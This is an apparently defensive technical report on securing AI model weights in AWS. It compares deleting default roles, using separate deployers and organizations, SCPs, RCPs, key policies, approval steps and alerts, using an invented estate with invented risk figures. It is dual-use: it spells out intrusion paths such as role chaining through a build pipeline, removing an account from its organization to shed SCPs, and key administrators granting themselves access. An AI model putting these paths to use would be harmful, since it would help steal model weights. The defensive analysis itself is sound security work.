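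According to the National Law Review, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers may redact these documents to protect cybersecurity, trade secrets or national security. A developer could plausibly redact its account layout on cybersecurity grounds alone.

The secrecy has a good reason. Anthropic says it redacts its public safety roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections, and a published graph of every path to the weights would be very useful to them. But without such a graph, the public has to take each company's word about those paths, which matter most here. Even an accurate list of controls can omit a deployer that can change them.

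An outside assessor could look for a path to a developer's weights without seeing the full configuration. Hu and Khurshid built a second version of TAC for customers who don't want to reveal theirs. The customer discloses some identities under anonymous labels, then answers questions about which of them hold which permissions, and can refuse any question. This version found both of the real companies' escalations within 60 questions, but it missed 27% of the synthetic ones even with 100. Any path it found to the weights would be real, but the assessor couldn't rule one out if it found none.

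## Which controls cut the paths to the weights

Five principals outside the weight account can reach the weights in the invented estate: the loader that fetches them for the serving machines, the deployer, the pipeline that can assume the deployer, the management administrator, and the delegate for Identity Center. The company can remove their edges one at a time, but the number of principals that can reach the weights doesn't fall steadily, and at one point it rises.

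### Deleting the default role

The easiest change is to delete the default administrator role from the weight account. This removes the edge from the management administrator to that role, but all five principals remain because a full administrator of the management account can create a new edge the same day through StackSets or Identity Center.

Deleting the role is still worthwhile because it cuts off support staff whose only power was to assume it, along with anyone who steals their credentials. A full administrator then has to create a role or an assignment before reaching the weights. New roles and assignments are rare in a weight account, so the company can set an alert for both.

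### A separate deployer and pipeline

The company then gives the weight account its own deployer and pipeline, in accounts used for nothing else, and deletes the old deployer's helper role in the weight account. The old deployer and pipeline can still reach the weights through the serving account, so they stay on the list. Adding the new pair raises the count from five to seven.

The list shrinks back to five entries when the company moves serving deployment to the new deployer and deletes the old deployer's helper role in the serving account. Those five are the loader, the new deployer, the new pipeline, the management administrator and the delegate.

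A company could easily make only the first change. The owner of the weight account can make it alone, and a reviewer who reads only that account's policies would then consider the job finished. The second change requires the serving team to give up the pipeline it shares with the rest of the company.

The path would stay open if the serving team kept releasing software through the old deployer and only forbade it to change the loader's permissions. The serving machines run as the loader, so whoever chooses their software can have it copy the weights.

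### A separate organization

The management administrator and the delegate both get their access through the organization, so the company must move the weights out of it to cut off both. AWS's *Multiple organizations* advises most customers to run one production organization and one for testing. It makes an exception for government and defense customers who must keep data of different classification levels apart, partly because an organization collects account names, billing data and activity logs centrally. An AWS architecture article also lists maximum isolation as a reason for having several organizations, since it can keep a security incident in one from affecting the others. A separate organization is also a reasonable place for the weights of a company's best model.

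The weight account, the serving account, and the accounts that contain the new deployer and pipeline all have to move to the new organization. If the deployer's account stayed behind, the old management administrator could take over the deployer and use its access to get into the new organization.

The new management account can invite each account directly. According to AWS, an account that accepts moves straight from the old organization to the new one. The old organization's SCPs then stop applying, so the new organization needs its own versions in place before the accounts arrive. AWS also doesn't delete the default administrator role when an account leaves. If the role is still in the serving account, the old management account keeps full control of that account after the move.

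The new organization needs its own management administrator, which adds a principal to the list. With only four member accounts, the company can manage single sign-on from the new management account and doesn't need a delegate. Four principals remain on the list: the loader, the new deployer, its pipeline and the new management administrator.

The separation also depends on where staff logins come from. Storm-0501 crossed between separate Azure tenants because their directories trusted one another. If both organizations use the same company login system, its administrators can enter both, so the reviewer has to add them to the list.

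The trainer stays in the old organization and still has to deliver checkpoints. AWS's *Considerations before removing an account from an organization* warns that policies restricted to one organization's members can cut off legitimate users after a move. The company should exempt only the trainer, and only for writes, because exempting the whole old organization would restore much of the access the move removed.

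### Why the holders matter more than the count

Each stage can use the invented probabilities from the original estate. Suppose the new pipeline has a 1% chance of a direct break-in within a year, versus 5% for the old one, because a team of eight runs it instead of 60 engineers. The other principals keep their earlier figures, and the new deployer and management administrator have the same figures as the old ones.

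| Stage | Principals that can reach the weights | Chance that at least one falls within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original estate | 5 | 8.3% |
| Default role deleted | 5 | 8.3% |
| Weight account has its own deployer and pipeline | 7 | 10.1% |
| Serving deployment moved as well | 5 | 4.4% |
| Separate organization | 4 | 3.5% |

The first and fourth rows have the same count, but the chance falls by almost half because the busy pipeline is gone. If the company moved to a separate organization and let all 60 engineers change the pipeline there, only four principals would remain, yet the chance would be 7.4%.

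By these figures, the separate organization adds little protection beyond the new pipeline. Its value depends on how exposed the old management account is. The table assumes a 0.5% chance that the old management administrator is compromised, which would be too low for a company that runs servers in that account. If the chance were 3%, the figure in the fourth row would rise to 6.8%, and leaving the old organization would halve it.

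The four remaining principals belong in a single tier, with the same secured laptops, separate logins and approval rules, because an intruder needs to compromise only the weakest one. If the same eight people run all four, one stolen login may give access to several of them. That risk is usually worth accepting, because the company then has to protect eight people instead of 60 engineers and the staff of a central cloud team. Eight is also well within RAND's limit of 20.

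Something has to read the weights to run the model, so no change to deployment or organization removes the loader. The remaining defenses for that path are the security of the serving machines and limits on how fast data can leave them.

### SCPs and RCPs on these paths

A company that doesn't want a second organization can cut some of the same edges with policies. An SCP restricts callers, so one attached to the weight account limits that account's own roles, including any role the delegate assigns to someone there. It doesn't limit the loader, which calls from the serving account. The SCP could stop all the weight account's roles from reading the bucket and let only the new deployer's helper change policies.

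The SCP also has to protect that exemption by stopping everyone else from changing the helper. Otherwise, someone who enters the account as an administrator could rewrite the helper's trust policy, assume the helper and use its exemption.

An RCP applies to the resource being accessed. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* lists 25 services that support them. The three that matter most here are storage, encryption keys and the Security Token Service, which issues role sessions. An RCP on the weight account can deny reads to everyone but the loader and stop everyone but the new deployer from assuming a role in the account.

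Unlike SCPs, RCPs apply to callers from the management account, so AWS would refuse the management administrator's request to assume the default role in the weight account. But the administrator can remove this block by detaching the RCP.

Policies on the weight account alone would still leave the delegate a path to the weights, because the delegate could assign someone to the serving account and take over the loader. The company also has to apply the policies to the serving account and the accounts of the new deployer and pipeline. The policies have to cover every way of entering a role, since AWS uses different requests for ordinary role assumption, single sign-on and pipelines that sign in through OpenID Connect.

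If the company gets all of this right, it removes the delegate from the list and leaves four names, without creating a new organization. But the fourth is the old management administrator, who also runs every other account in the company. The delegate could also get back on the list through a group with access to the management account, or through an account with delegated power over SCPs and RCPs.

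Neither kind of policy restricts service-linked roles, which AWS's own services use. RCPs also don't apply to AWS managed keys, which AWS creates and controls on a customer's behalf, so the company should encrypt the weights with a key it manages itself.

### Bucket policies and key policies

A bucket policy can deny access to everyone except the loader, including callers from the management account. But anyone who becomes an administrator of the weight account can normally edit the policy, and in the original estate that includes every principal on the list except the loader. Someone with central root access can also delete the policy.

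An encryption key is harder to take over through a central root session than a bucket is. The session can remove a bucket policy, but none of its five available tasks changes a key policy. In AWS, nobody can use a key unless a policy or grant explicitly allows it, not even the account's root user or the person who created the key.

The default settings remove much of this protection. According to AWS's *Default key policy*, a new key's policy lets the owning account grant access through ordinary permissions policies. Any administrator of the weight account can then let a role use the key. The company can omit the statement that allows this and name the loader as the key's only user. An intruder who enters the account through the default role could then download the encrypted file but not decrypt it.

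AWS separates key administrators, who manage a key, from key users, who encrypt and decrypt with it, but warns that administrators can change the key's policy to give themselves permission to use the key. They can also create grants, which allow someone to use a key without changing its policy. Any key administrator who can also get the file therefore counts as a principal that can reach the weights.

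A company can keep the key in a different account from the bucket, with different administrators, so that an intruder would need access to both accounts. This helps against a break-in to the weight account, but it doesn't block the old deployer's path through the serving account, because the loader can both read the file and use the key.

The policies also differ in who can remove them.

| Policy | Whom it restricts | Who can remove it |
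|---|---|---|
| SCP on the weight account | The account's own users and roles, including its root user | The management account, or a delegate for SCPs |
| RCP on the weight account | Callers from any account who use its bucket, keys or roles | The management account, or a delegate for RCPs |
| Bucket policy | Callers from any account who use the bucket | The weight account's administrators, or a central root session, unless an SCP prevents it |
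| Key policy | Anyone who wants to use the key | The key's administrators, unless an SCP prevents it |

SCPs can protect the bucket and key policies from the weight account's administrators, but not from a full administrator of the management account, who can remove the SCPs. This is the main argument for keeping the weights in a separate organization, where that administrator would belong to the small team that guards them.

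### Why an organization-wide perimeter admits a chain

Many companies use such policies to build a data perimeter. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* describes a perimeter as limits that let only trusted identities use trusted resources from expected networks. Trusted identities usually include every user and role in the company's accounts, and one condition that checks the caller's organization can cover them all.

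That condition blocks principals outside the organization but allows a chained session. When a role makes a request, AWS checks the condition against that role, not against whoever assumed it. Suppose an intruder controls the pipeline. The pipeline assumes the deployer, and the deployer assumes its helper in the serving account. The intruder then uses the loader through the helper to read the weights. The perimeter allows every request in this chain because each comes from a member of the organization. The condition also allows requests from the management account.

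The same is true of a perimeter around role assumption. Wiz's *How to use AWS Resource Control Policies* explains a sample RCP from AWS that lets only the company's own accounts and named suppliers assume its roles. This would stop an outsider from exploiting a trust policy that lets anyone assume the role, but it would not stop a build server from exploiting one that trusts the company's build account.

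Network conditions can stop some intruders that identity conditions admit. At Hugging Face, the agents used a server's AWS credentials from two outside hosting providers, and a rule that accepted requests only from the company's networks could have blocked those requests. Such a rule would not stop an intruder working from the compromised build server, because that server is already on an expected network.

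AWS offers a stricter network check for servers, which compares the network a request comes from with the one where the server received its credentials. This check probably doesn't cover role chaining. AWS includes the necessary information only in requests signed with the server's own role credentials, and its sample policies skip requests that lack it. Each later role in the chain uses different credentials, so the company would need a separate network rule for each one.

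AWS describes perimeters as coarse-grained controls that don't replace finer ones. A finer condition on the weight bucket would allow access only from the loader's role, blocking sessions of the deployer or a newly assigned administrator. It would not block anyone who had taken over the loader, because their requests would come from the allowed role.

### How companies build their perimeters

In 2026, Datadog found that 55% of organizations on AWS use data perimeters, up from 40% a year earlier. Most rely on policies attached to individual resources.

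| Where the company sets the perimeter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket policies | 33% | 47% |
| Network endpoint policies | 13% | 19% |
| SCPs | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| RCPs | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Any of these | 40% | 55% |

The percentages cover organizations with at least one storage bucket, network endpoint, SCP or RCP. One company can use several methods, so the rows overlap.

The 55% is a generous count because Datadog included any company with at least one policy that checks the caller's account, organization, network or a similar property. A company that restricts one bucket to its office network counts the same as one that protects every account. The 2.3% excludes companies whose SCPs only ban certain actions without checking any of these properties, so it doesn't measure overall SCP use.

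Many chains end with a role that has administrator permissions, and an account administrator can usually remove a perimeter that exists only in a bucket policy. A perimeter set by an SCP or RCP would survive a takeover of that account, but few companies set one this way. Datadog also found that 96% of organizations use AWS Organizations, so most companies already have the structure they would need to do so.

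### Accounts that leave the organization

SCPs and RCPs protect an account only while it belongs to the organization. *CIRT insights*, by AWS's incident response team, warns that intruders who gain control of a member account have begun removing it from its organization. The SCPs then no longer apply, the central activity log stops recording the account's events, and GuardDuty's findings stop reaching the central security account.

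In the invented estate, an SCP might stop the person whom the delegate assigned from reading the weights or changing the key policy. But if that person can take the weight account out of the organization, the SCP will no longer apply to it. Of the controls described so far, only the bucket policy, the key policy and the account's own roles would still apply, and an administrator might be able to change all of them.

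The remedy is an SCP that denies member accounts permission to leave the organization. In July 2026, Classmethod (2026), a Japanese cloud consultancy, attached one by hand and confirmed that AWS refused a request to leave. AWS's incident responders say this SCP is the most effective control against this tactic and takes the least work.

Since July 10, 2026, AWS has automatically attached such an SCP to new organizations created in the web console. Existing organizations and new ones created with code don't get it, so a company could set up a separate organization for its weights in late 2026 and still lack the control. Administrators can also edit the SCP or attach it to only part of the organization.

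The SCP doesn't stop the management account from removing a member account. The company should set an alert for any request to leave the organization or to remove or invite an account, and respond at once, because the request can be among the last events the central log receives from that account.

Some companies need to remove accounts from their organization, for example when they sell a subsidiary. AWS suggests creating a separate branch of the organization without the SCP that blocks accounts from leaving. The management account moves an account there shortly before it leaves. An account that holds weights should spend as little time there as possible, because any of its administrators could then remove it from the organization.

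### Two-person approval

A company can also make a path harder to use by requiring a second person's approval. With AWS's Multi-party approval service, a chosen team has to approve a request before AWS carries it out, even if the person asking already has the necessary permission (AWS, 2026). A stolen administrator login therefore isn't enough to get the request carried out.

AWS's multi-party approval doesn't cover any of the estate's paths to the weights. *What is Multi-party approval?* lists only a few operations, which concern AWS Backup and a payment encryption service. The list doesn't include assuming a role, reading a bucket or editing a policy.

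AWS Backup can protect a copy of the weights by storing it in an isolated vault. If intruders take over the original account, a team can approve access to the vault from a separate recovery account. This would reduce how much permanent emergency access the company needs to the weight account.

The approvers log in through Identity Center, which the delegate controls in the original estate. Until February 2026, an Identity Center administrator could reset an approver's credentials and vote as that person. AWS now emails the approver a six-digit code before each vote (AWS, 2026). The company's email administrators may be the next people to consider, since they might be able to read that code.

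For everything else, the company has to build its own approval step, and the pipeline is the best place to start. If the old pipeline's 5% chance of a break-in comes entirely from its 60 engineers, who are equally and independently at risk, each engineer has about a 0.085% chance of being compromised within the year. If every change needs two engineers, an intruder has to compromise at least two of them, which has about a 0.13% chance of happening.

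The true figure would be higher, because one malicious package can reach many developers' computers at once, as the nx package could, and a busy reviewer may approve a change without reading it. An intruder who compromises a tool inside the pipeline, as happened with Trivy, also doesn't need an engineer's login. But even if approval removed only half of the 5%, it would protect the weights more than eliminating the combined risk from the management administrator and the deployer.

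Requiring approval for each fetch doesn't suit the loader, because serving machines fetch weights whenever they start and nobody can review every request. The company can instead require approval for changes to the loader's software and permissions.

### Alerts for chained sessions

Elastic's *AWS STS Role Chaining* describes an alert that fires the first time one role assumes another. Build systems chain roles routinely, so Elastic suggests excluding known pairs. In a large organization that list can be long and hard to maintain, but the new deployer and its pipeline would need only a few entries. The alert is useful for catching new paths, but it would not fire if an intruder took over the pipeline and used one of the excluded pairs.

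### What the controls cost

The new pipeline slows deployment, including bug fixes and security updates, because a team of eight has to release every change to the serving machines and most changes also need a reviewer. The company needs a fast procedure for urgent updates, but skipping review would reopen a path to the weights.

Recovery becomes harder too. If a key policy names only one user and someone deletes that user, the company needs AWS Support's help to use the key again. Approval teams can also fail, because people change jobs or stop responding. With only eight people, two departures and a holiday could leave a process one approver short. AWS introduced test requests to find such gaps before an emergency (*Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026). For the management account, AWS recommends a recovery process that doesn't depend on any one person and a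 monthly or quarterly review of who can use its root login.

A mistake in a strict policy can also take the product offline. An RCP that accidentally denies the loader access would stop new serving machines from fetching the model. AWS strongly recommends trying RCPs on test accounts first, so the company needs a test copy of the setup, without the real weights.

A separate organization costs the most, because the company has to duplicate its policies, security tools, audit logs and daily operations. It also loses volume discounts across the two organizations. For an AI company, the lost discounts could be significant, because the serving machines would move with the weights and may be among its largest expenses. In November 2025, AWS began letting companies manage bills for several organizations centrally, which removes some of the paperwork.

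Sharing tools between the two organizations can also recreate the paths the company has just removed. A security team that scans the old organization will want to connect its scanner to the new one, and a finance team will want cost reports from it. Each connection needs a role in the new organization that trusts an account in the old one, and the scanner's role might be able to read the weights. The team that runs the new organization has to refuse these connections or run its own copy of each tool.

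For most companies, the new pipeline and the SCP that stops accounts from leaving the organization are probably the best value. A separate organization makes sense when the weights are valuable enough to justify a second set of tools, or when too many people and programs can use the old management account and the company can't realistically remove their access.
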